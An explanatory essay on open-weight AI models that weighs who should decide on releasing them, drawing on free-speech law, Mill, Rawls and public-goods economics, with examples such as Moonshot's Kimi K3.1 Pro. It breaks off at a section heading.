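# Who should decide whether powerful AI models are open to everyone

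## What an open model is, and what is being decided

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Some developers publish the weights so anyone can download them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over this choice since at least 2019. The same model may help a student or a small business and also help someone write malicious software, and a developer cannot take a model back after publishing its weights.

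The weights matter because they hold what the model has learned. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that, during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the system can predict text and then produce it. Anyone with the finished numbers and enough computing power can run the model and alter it without the developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service.

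### What the user gains and the developer gives up

If a clinic uses a closed model, every question about a patient goes to the developer's servers. If it instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, its confidential patient records stay in the building. The clinic can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own examples, with far less data and computing power than the original training took. And it can keep the same version for as long as it has the hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this stability among the benefits of running a model locally, since the provider of a hosted model can change it without notice.

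The clinic also controls the safeguards. A closed service usually has filters that check what people type and what the model produces, but a downloaded model lacks them unless its new owner installs some. Developers also train their models to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so whoever downloads them can wear it away with further training. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warns that downloading makes it easier to erode or disable safety controls. Attackers can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer then has a chance to notice and respond.

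A company that runs its own model can require users to identify themselves, cap how much they use it, watch for signs of misuse and block an account at any time. This arrangement is usually called structured access. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the company can do none of this, and it may never learn who is using the model or for what. If researchers later discover that the model gives dangerous help with some task, the company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

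Nor can it recall the old one. After thousands of people have saved a file, deleting the original changes very little. This makes the choice lopsided: a developer can publish the weights of a closed model next month or next year, but it cannot close an open one. (Keeping weights closed is not foolproof either. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it published the weights, and according to Solaiman the weights leaked twelve days later.)

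So if a developer wants a change to appear in every copy of an open model, it has to make that change before release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the strongest open-weight model. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### From fully closed to fully open

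A model can be secret, completely public, or somewhere in between. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, whose site hosts many published models, sorted this range into six levels. The examples below are hers except for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps not even the news that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher, at its announcement |
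| Staged release | Access that widens in steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A chat page or app on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API access | A connection that lets outside programs query the model and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3, as first released |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
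| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

Staged release fits awkwardly into this list because it is more a timetable than a degree of openness. GPT-2 started near the closed end and was eventually available to download. At several of the levels, developers can also limit access to people they have approved. This works tolerably for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke permission. Solaiman considers it unreliable for a downloadable model, because an approved user can send the file to someone else. A release decision therefore covers whether to release a model, when, to whom and in what form.

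The two most open levels correspond roughly to open weights and open-source AI, terms that politicians and journalists often use interchangeably. An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to use it and study how it was made, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. With weights alone, a user can test how the model behaves but cannot look up what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about adopting models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

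Permission is separate from disclosure. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 allows anyone to run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge. But a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The programmer Willison (2026) credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials. On misuse, the licence requires only that users obey applicable law. Such a licence can bind an identifiable cloud company but does little to restrain an anonymous user who runs the model on a rented server.

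### Available is not the same as accessible

People need more than published weights to use a model. Solaiman and colleagues call a component "available" if the developer has released it, and "accessible" if people have the hardware, money and technical skill to use it, and documentation good enough to make it useful. Universal access, meaning that anyone who wants to use a model can, depends on the model being accessible in this sense.

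Kimi K3 shows how far apart the two can be. On the model's description page, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI wrote that it was making frontier intelligence "openly available", which is accurate in the sense just given. The download is free, but it is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), estimated that an enthusiast at home would need about 25 Mac mini computers with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and that the connections between the machines would probably still be too slow for practical use. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) at each step, which saves computation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next step may use different ones.

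Running a leading open model has become more expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek v3, one of the best open-weight models of early 2025, needed eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before servers and electricity. Sixty-four such chips at the same price would cost about $2 million. DeepSeek also offered small versions of its R1 model, some of which run on a personal computer, and most people who installed "DeepSeek" at home in 2025 were using one of those. Moonshot published no similar range of small versions for K3.

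Most people who use K3 will therefore use it as a service. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. A customer of one of these companies can switch to another and keep using K3, while a user of a closed model has no such choice. But the customer's questions still go to someone else's servers, and the host can monitor use, change the terms or close the account. Only those who can afford the machines can use the model privately, alter it freely and keep it permanently, as the clinic wanted. A closed model with a free chat page may well be accessible to more people than an open model of this size.

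### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. In February 2019 the laboratory announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied the possible harms. Some researchers criticised this approach and others recommended it. Solaiman found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2 than before. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly more open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed.

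Meta helped make open-weight language models popular again when it released Llama in 2023, and DeepSeek drew wide attention to Chinese open releases with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too, but reserve their most capable systems for their own services. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American limits on chip exports make open release more attractive to Chinese companies like Moonshot, because other firms then run the model on hardware those firms already own. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot first offered the model through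 its own services and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It met that deadline, releasing the weights about twelve days after the hosted model, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months to release a model with roughly one two-thousandth as many parameters.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lags at release show no obvious trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and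 64 for K3.1 Pro.

These figures deserve some caution. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of tests gives misleading comparisons between models from different years. Raschka used an index designed for comparisons over time, which partly addresses this problem. He also points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale. A single general figure also hides differences between tasks. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3.1 Pro's weights came out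 later, but its general score may overstate its hacking ability because Moonshot had cut the model's hacking data.

### Three questions

Arguments about open models often confuse three separate questions: whether everyone should have the model, who has the right to decide that, and what procedure they should use to decide.

Suppose the director of the clinic thinks Moonshot was right to publish K3.1 Pro. She can afford a share in the hardware, her patients' records stay private, and she believes other people should have the same chance. She therefore answers yes to the first question. She may still object to how the decision was made, because one company chose the release date, the licence and which abilities to remove. If it had left the hacking data in, her own computers might have been among the targets, and neither she nor any public body that answers to her would have had a say. She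 can consistently believe that Moonshot decided well but had no right to decide alone. Philosophers call the right to make decisions that bind others legitimacy, and they distinguish it from the quality of those decisions.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone can think a release is reckless but still believe the developer was entitled to decide because it built the model, just as someone can defend a newspaper's right to print an article that would have been better left out.

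Who decides is a separate question from how they decide. A government entitled to restrict a model could do so after public hearings, on published evidence and with a route of appeal, or it could do so overnight by order. The American dispute of 2026 over a ban is partly about this kind of procedure. Developers face the same choice on a smaller scale, since they can wait for results from outside testers before releasing a model or announce a release date and keep to it.

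In practice, developers mostly decide. Solaiman said so in 2023, adding that the field had no standards body for responsible release, and Moonshot's conduct in 2026 fits that description. Whether developers should decide is harder to settle by measurement than whether a model should be open. Whether a model should be open depends partly on marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools, so a new test of K3.1 Pro could change the answer within a week. The clinic's director would learn very little from that test about whether Moonshot should have made the decision.

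## Liberty: the freedom to publish a model and to use one in private

Moonshot exercised the freedom to publish a model when it put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online. A clinic exercises the freedom to use one in private when it runs a model on its own machines, where nobody else can see its patients' records. People who defend open models in the name of freedom often mean both, but each needs its own argument because a government could restrict one without the other. It could let developers publish whatever they liked and still require every user to keep a log for inspectors, or it could ban new releases and leave alone everyone who already has a copy.

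Both freedoms are freedoms from interference, and neither obliges anyone to help. If Moonshot is free to publish its weights, OpenAI is also free to withhold its own. The clinic may run a model privately if it can find one, but it cannot demand that somebody build one. So these arguments show at most that nobody should stop an open release.

### The freedom to publish

The developer's argument has three premises:

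1. People may share what they have made or learned.
2. Model weights fall under that freedom.
3. Preventing publication needs a stronger justification than punishing misuse.

If all three hold, a government should normally let developers release weights and prosecute the people who do harm with them.

Few people reject the first premise, though everyone allows exceptions. A doctor may not share what she learned from a patient, and a thief may not share what he stole. People may also give away objects, such as a chair or a kitchen knife, so the premise could cover model weights either as ideas or as objects. If publishing weights is like publishing a book, the developer gets the strong protection that liberal societies give to speech. If it is more like handing out tools, the developer is still free to do it, but an ordinary safety reason may be enough to limit that freedom, as with medicines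 or explosives.

### Speech, tool or both

American judges have worked through this question in detail because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Their cases help show why the question is hard, though the amendment does not bind other governments and a moral argument cannot rest on it.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. Export rules required him to ask the State Department for permission to share it, and the department refused for both the program and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. Two of the three judges who heard the appeal agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly declined to rule on object code, the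 ones and zeros that the machine runs. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, so the ruling has no legal force. Other judges took up its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. So even if model weights are speech, a government may sometimes restrict them.

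The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, draws on these cases to argue that weights are not speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and even a skilled engineer must run the model or analyse it by computer to learn anything about it. A defender of open models might reply that seismograph readings are just as unreadable and are still scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that people use those readings to describe the world, whereas they use weights mainly to make a machine do something.

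Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech merely because sharing them is the best way to convey how the model works. Borrowing a reply from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, he says that this reasoning would make everything speech, since the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, and the most instructive lesson in bank robbery is to rob a bank.

An article on the legal website Lawfare takes the opposite view, calling language models "pure speech" because they model human expression and are made of it. If so, a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. The article concedes that the point is contestable, and one difficulty is identifying who is speaking. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, another Lawfare article, gives the example that ChatGPT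 might name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. It nevertheless accepts that some laws on model weights could be unconstitutional.

Model weights are probably best seen as both speech and machines. *Code as Speech*, a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, points out that source code already has this double status in law, since a programmer can copyright it like a book and patent it like a machine. Weights are more like a machine than source code is, but people use them to read, write and think. The legal scholar Peter Salib compares what AI models produce to loudspeakers and other aids to speech, which the First Amendment protects less strictly than speech itself. A city may limit a loudspeaker's volume, but it would need a much better reason to ban loudspeakers altogether.

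If this is right, much of the developer's claim depends on the users' claim. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have one, noting that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads the code on the disc. But he adds that most people use closed models or access a model through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That argument is weaker for people who cannot safely use someone else's server.

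The law remains unsettled. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files that could program a 3D printer to make a gun, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment covers some code, but not code that is purely functional and has no expressive use. The company lost because it had not given enough facts to show that its files were more than purely functional. In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is covered by the First Amendment without further signs of expressiveness. A broad yes would help developers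 who publish model weights, but they would still have to show that a file nobody can read communicates something.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system requiring a licence to publish weights should contain First Amendment protections, even while it is unclear whether weights are speech. These could resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. Developers and regulators could both accept such a procedure without first settling whether weights are speech.

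### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint is an order that stops publication in advance. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought that freedom of the press meant the absence of such orders, and that the state could still punish criminal material after it was published. One reason for the distinction is that the state must prove what somebody did in order to punish them, while a restraint rests on a prediction about what readers will do. The public cannot easily check that prediction, because the state has suppressed the material they would need to see.

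The *Progressive* case shows how this works when the predicted harm is extreme. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, sent the US Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine's editors believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The department asked the magazine to remove the technical passages and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government went to court.

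In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) barred a magazine from publishing technical material about the hydrogen bomb until the case was over. He accepted that the law presumes heavily against prior restraint, and he knew of no earlier order quite like it. He had first offered the two sides a panel of mediators, but that failed. He agreed that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes large industry and many scientists. But he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He also saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

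Warren's central argument rested on a "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

The order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, included his own bomb design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979. No higher court ever ruled on Warren's decision. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* notes that it remains one of the few decisions in which an American judge has stopped a newspaper or magazine from publishing.

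So the third premise can be a strong presumption without being absolute. Warren gave it great weight and still ruled against the magazine. A single judge's temporary order is weak authority, however, and his reasoning has a gap, because anyone can make the disparity of risk look enormous by describing a terrible enough outcome. To justify a restraint, a government should also show that the outcome is reasonably likely and that the restraint would make it less likely. On the second point, Warren argued that even a delay can matter with weapons of this kind. But Hansen had worked out a design independently, and a group of government-funded scientists complained that the government's own court statements had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct.

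The way Warren reached his decision also supports the worry about secret predictions. He relied on written statements and never heard the experts cross-examined. The most important statements were classified, and the magazine's lawyers could read them only if they agreed not to tell their clients what they said.

The end of the case does not prove that publication was harmless or that every restraint is futile. More than thirty years later, Bostrom and his co-authors thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the editors had chosen badly. A secret that several people can work out from library books is hard to keep, but an amateur cannot reconstruct the weights of a model that was very expensive to train, although another laboratory may build something similar.

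Weights are also easier to use than Morland's article, because someone who downloads a model needs only hardware to run it, while a reader of the article still needed factories and scientists. If a model gave serious help with a catastrophic attack, the case for stopping its release would therefore be stronger than the case against *The Progressive*. Punishment afterwards would also do less good, because the attacker might be anonymous or abroad, and the developer could not recall the file.

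On the other hand, an editor can cut the dangerous paragraphs from an article and print the rest, but a model's abilities are spread through billions of numbers, so a ban takes away the clinic's summaries along with the criminal's malware. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from K3.1 Pro is the closest equivalent to an editor's cut. Warren remarked that most of the magazine's readers did not need the part the government wanted removed, and the same applies to a model where a developer can make such a cut well.

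### A dissident and someone else's server

Through the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), Alex Gladstein trains activists to use AI. His article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, opens with an imagined dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company. Its staff may be able to read them, a government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. So she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop.

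The argument behind the story is that people are entitled to think, write and plan without the state watching, that they now do some of this with AI, and that only a model on their own machine keeps it private. Anyone who objects to the police reading diaries will find the first claim hard to deny. The second is increasingly true. Gladstein has seen activists use AI to build apps for the families of political prisoners and a way to communicate when the internet is down. These successes show that AI helps activists, but they are weaker evidence that activists need open models. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, his July 2026 essay, describes agent software as the turning point, and that software can run on Claude or ChatGPT as well as on open models.

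The last step is where the argument overreaches. Gladstein calls open weights "the only way" for a dissident to use AI without leaking information. His own organisation has recommended others. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) compared three arrangements, in rising order of privacy:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What can still go wrong | Open weights needed? |
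|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, which mixes her queries with other people's | Her identity, in part | The developer receives the text, which may itself give her away | No |
| Secure enclave, sealed hardware that processes encrypted data | The text, even from the company running the model | The hardware or its software may be flawed | At the time, yes |
| Model on her own device | Everything she types | Someone may seize or infect the device | Yes |

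A proxy does little to protect a plan that contains names and a meeting place, and an enclave is much better. The newsletter's remark that enclaves worked only with open models described the services on sale in December 2025, but an enclave does not inherently require public weights. A developer could run a closed model inside one and let outsiders check that the developer cannot read what users type. If such services became common and trustworthy, privacy alone would no longer require open release. A user would still depend on the company's willingness to serve her, which is a separate objection to closed models.

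The laptop is also less safe than the story suggests. Gladstein writes that its user can work "with no fear of any information being leaked", but she also has to spread the news before dawn, and her messages leave the machine. An assistant that searches the web or sends email for her leaves traces too.

Her example also supports releasing some models much better than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for any laptop, while Gladstein admits that phone-sized models are too weak to run the assistants that activists need, so the dissident needs a model between these sizes. The Human Rights Foundation has welcomed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B as a step in that direction. It has about one hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters and, compressed to half a byte per parameter, would take up about 14 gigabytes. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #13* also describes Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is meant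 to run private assistants on a Mac or PC.

A government could therefore restrict the release of only the very largest models without affecting what she runs on her laptop. She would still lose indirectly, because a trusted group abroad could otherwise host a large open model for her in an enclave, and developers could use large models to train better small ones. But these are weaker reasons for release than her need for the file itself in the original story. The privacy case for releasing a model is strongest when the model is useful and small enough for an ordinary person to run.

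Privacy also protects people who intend harm. The newsletter that compared the three arrangements also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic revealed this, and could investigate because the group was using its service, which gave it the same access to users' activity that makes a company's server dangerous for a dissident. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no AI company could have noticed.

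### Harm that comes through someone else

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. Both sides in the dispute over open models can appeal to this harm principle, because the harm they are arguing about usually comes through a third party.

Suppose a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital. A defender of open release can say that the developer attacked nobody, and that the state should stop or punish the criminal, who made a free choice. An advocate of restriction can answer that Mill allowed coercion to prevent harm, and that if the police cannot find the criminal, the last chance to prevent the attack may be before the release. Scholars of Mill disagree about whether he would let the state restrict only conduct that is itself harmful, or any conduct if restricting it would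 prevent harm. There is also the question of how far a developer is responsible for what strangers do.

Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the words lead almost directly to violence. Releasing a model's weights looks more like printing the newspaper, since weeks may pass and a criminal must still decide to attack. But a capable model, unlike a newspaper, can also help carry out the attack.

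His other case, the sale of poisons, is closer. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it. Since they also buy it for innocent purposes, a ban would wrong those buyers. Mill preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A company does roughly the same when it identifies its users and watches for misuse. A register works less well for a downloaded model, because the first person to download it can copy it and pass it on.

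If a ban on releases leaves the dissident with no private way to plan, and the police arrest her, the ban has also contributed to harm through a third party. The harm principle does not settle which of these harms should count for more. Mill thought that harm to others was necessary to justify interference but not always enough. For example, the candidate who wins a job disappoints all the others, and society rightly allows it. To choose between a ban, a register and open sale, a government would have to estimate how many people each would hurt and how badly. It would also have to ask who could read the register, because Mill wanted it as evidence for an honest court and the dissident has no reason to expect one.

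## Equality: whether fairness requires open models

The freedom to run a model in private is of little use to someone without a computer that can run it. Defenders of open models therefore often also argue that AI is becoming a means to income, knowledge and opportunity, and that a society should distribute such means fairly. When a few firms sell access, people get what they can pay for. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) describes how providers already charge more for greater accuracy, speed and reasoning ability. Published weights are free to everyone, so open release seems to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly.

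This argument has a stronger conclusion than the arguments from liberty. If it is right, a society that leaves its poorest members without useful AI has treated them unfairly, even if nobody has interfered with them, so leaving Moonshot free to publish is not enough.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the view that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. They introduce it with two historical cases that show its appeal. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save both mother and child in a difficult birth. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 patent on the three-point seat belt without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments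 for the view concern human rights, beneficence, the luck of where one is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the global economy.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a claim to a material benefit, and that the mere opportunity to benefit falls short of it. Releasing a model can leave people with only the opportunity, since most of those who could download Kimi K3 have nothing to run it on. Volvo's free patent worked quickly because every carmaker already had a factory. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count the release of models as one of several routes to shared benefit. They also concede that most ordinary uses of AI aren't yet needed to secure people's human rights, so the claim is stronger for some uses than for others, and may grow.

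### What Rawls would add

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of fair distribution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked how a society should share out "primary goods", the things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists these as basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices and positions, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

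AI is not on Rawls's list of primary goods. Rawls died in 2002, and others have extended his theory to AI. *AI Literacy* proposes adding an understanding of AI to the list. A more modest approach is to keep the list as it is and ask how AI changes people's shares of the goods already on it. For example, if employers come to expect applicants to work with AI, a person without it will earn less, whether or not AI is itself a primary good. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues along these lines that a society's main institutions now work partly through AI, so principles of justice apply to AI in those institutions.

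Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Suppose one economy gives everybody 10,000 a year. A second gives the poorest group 30,000 and the richest 150,000, and a third gives these groups 20,000 and 500,000. The principle favours the second, because the poorest do best there, even though the first is more equal and the third makes the rich much richer.

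The principle would permit the open release of a model even if a bank gained a thousand times as much from it as a village school. But it also requires open release to do better for the worst-off than every other feasible policy, including those that cost money. That is a harder test than the egalitarian argument began with, because doing better than sale by a few firms is not enough.

Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity, and gave it priority over the difference principle. As Gilabert (2015) explains in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Open models may not achieve this when people compete. Suppose two equally able pupils want the last place on a university course. One uses a free model and the other's parents pay for a better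 one. The first pupil may write better essays than she would have written without AI and still lose the place. Because Rawls put fair opportunity first, her gain would not excuse the unfairness. However, richer parents could already hire tutors, and a free model may narrow that advantage.

This theory does not by itself establish a duty to publish weights, for two reasons. Rawls's principles govern a society's main institutions, so they apply more directly to a legislature than to a developer like Moonshot. He also assumed, for simplicity, a society closed to the rest of the world. A developer in Beijing and a pupil in Nairobi belong to different societies, so applying the theory to them requires something like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's global claim.

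### Are weights a public good?

Advocates often call open models a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the economic definition. A good is public if and only if one person's use leaves no less for others (non-rivalrous) and nobody can exclude others from using it (non-excludable). National defence meets both conditions and a bowl of rice meets neither. A film in a cinema meets only the first, which makes it what economists call a club good, since the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

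The weights of a closed model are like the film. Another copy would take nothing away from the developer's own, but the developer can keep people out. Once it publishes the weights and thousands of people have copied them, it can no longer keep people out, and the weights become a public good. They don't fit that definition perfectly, because Moonshot could still sue a large cloud company for reselling K3 without an agreement.

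Computing power remains a private good. A chip being used to answer one person's question cannot be used for another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse to share it. Moonshot ran short of computing power soon after it launched K3, though it could never have run short of the model's weights. The encyclopedia draws the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, and any particular engine, which is not.

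Weights can be a public good in this sense without being good for the public. A computer virus posted online also fits the definition. But the definition explains why a market may supply too few open models. Suppose two health services would each gain $100 million from a medical model that costs $150 million to train. If they split the bill, each ends up $25 million ahead. If one pays for everything and publishes the weights, it loses $50 million while the other gains $100 million without paying. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to pay, and the model may never be trained.

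Many economists see this free-rider problem as a reason for governments to pay for public goods. Companies publish models at their own expense because an open model can bring them customers and attention, but they can stop when that no longer suits them. Anyone who relies on open models to make AI fair is therefore relying on these companies' business plans. The French company Mistral, for example, started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory but withheld the weights of its Mistral Large model in early 2024, according to an essay from the policy institute Chatham House.

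### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Developers often say that open release democratises AI. A small Kenyan company could, for example, fine-tune an open-weight model to tutor children in Kikuyu, a language with millions of speakers. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, separates four meanings of the phrase and shows that they can conflict.

| What is democratised | What it means | What the release changes in Kenya |
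|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Children get a tutor in their own language |
| Development | More people can build and adapt AI | The company can alter the model, but could not afford to train one like it |
| Benefits (the paper's term is "profits") | More people share in the gains | The company keeps its fees after paying for chips, and the developer's own profits stay where they were |
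| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Nothing |

Neither the company nor the parents have a vote on whether the developer keeps the next version closed. A release can thus greatly expand the use of a model without changing who makes decisions about it.

The two can even conflict. If Kenyans had a vote, they might choose to delay a model they thought would flood an election with fake recordings. Seger and her co-authors give governance the leading role because somebody has to settle the trade-offs among the other three. But governments that speak of democratising AI don't always mean governance. The Observer Research Foundation's *Democratising AI*, written around India's AI summit of February 2026, extends the term from use to the resources and skills for building and adapting models, which would mainly help the Kenyan company with development.

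### The objection from computers, skill and capital

A freely downloadable model is most useful to people who already have chips, engineers and money. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised this objection in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accepted that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. But a few large companies still control the computing power, the data and much of the software for building models, and the three concluded that openness alone does not change that.

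Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, repeated the point in *Open Source* (2026). She says that traditional open-source software arguably did spread power, and that people now wrongly assume open AI models will do the same. She criticizes governments for treating openness as an answer to an infrastructure problem that it doesn't solve, but she has no objection to the models themselves. Signal uses a small open one to blur faces in photographs on the user's own phone.

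AI computing power is unequally distributed. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's total. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for which 75 people from universities, companies, governments and charities registered. The participants largely agreed that AI should serve shared prosperity, but some of their proposals aimed to make more things open and others to make sure that people could use what was already open.

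The objection is correct if it means that open release will not make people equal, but the egalitarian argument only needs open release to be fairer than sale by a few firms. Much of the evidence also concerns who can train a leading model, which a pupil who wants help with algebra does not need to do.

The objection would be much stronger if open release made the worst-off worse off. A supermarket chain might use a free model to cut its costs and drive a corner shop out of business, but the chain can also afford a closed model, and the shopkeeper perhaps cannot. Such harm would count against openness only if it were greater than under paid access, and neither Whittaker's interview nor the workshop contains evidence that it is.

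### Cheap hosting, small models and local languages

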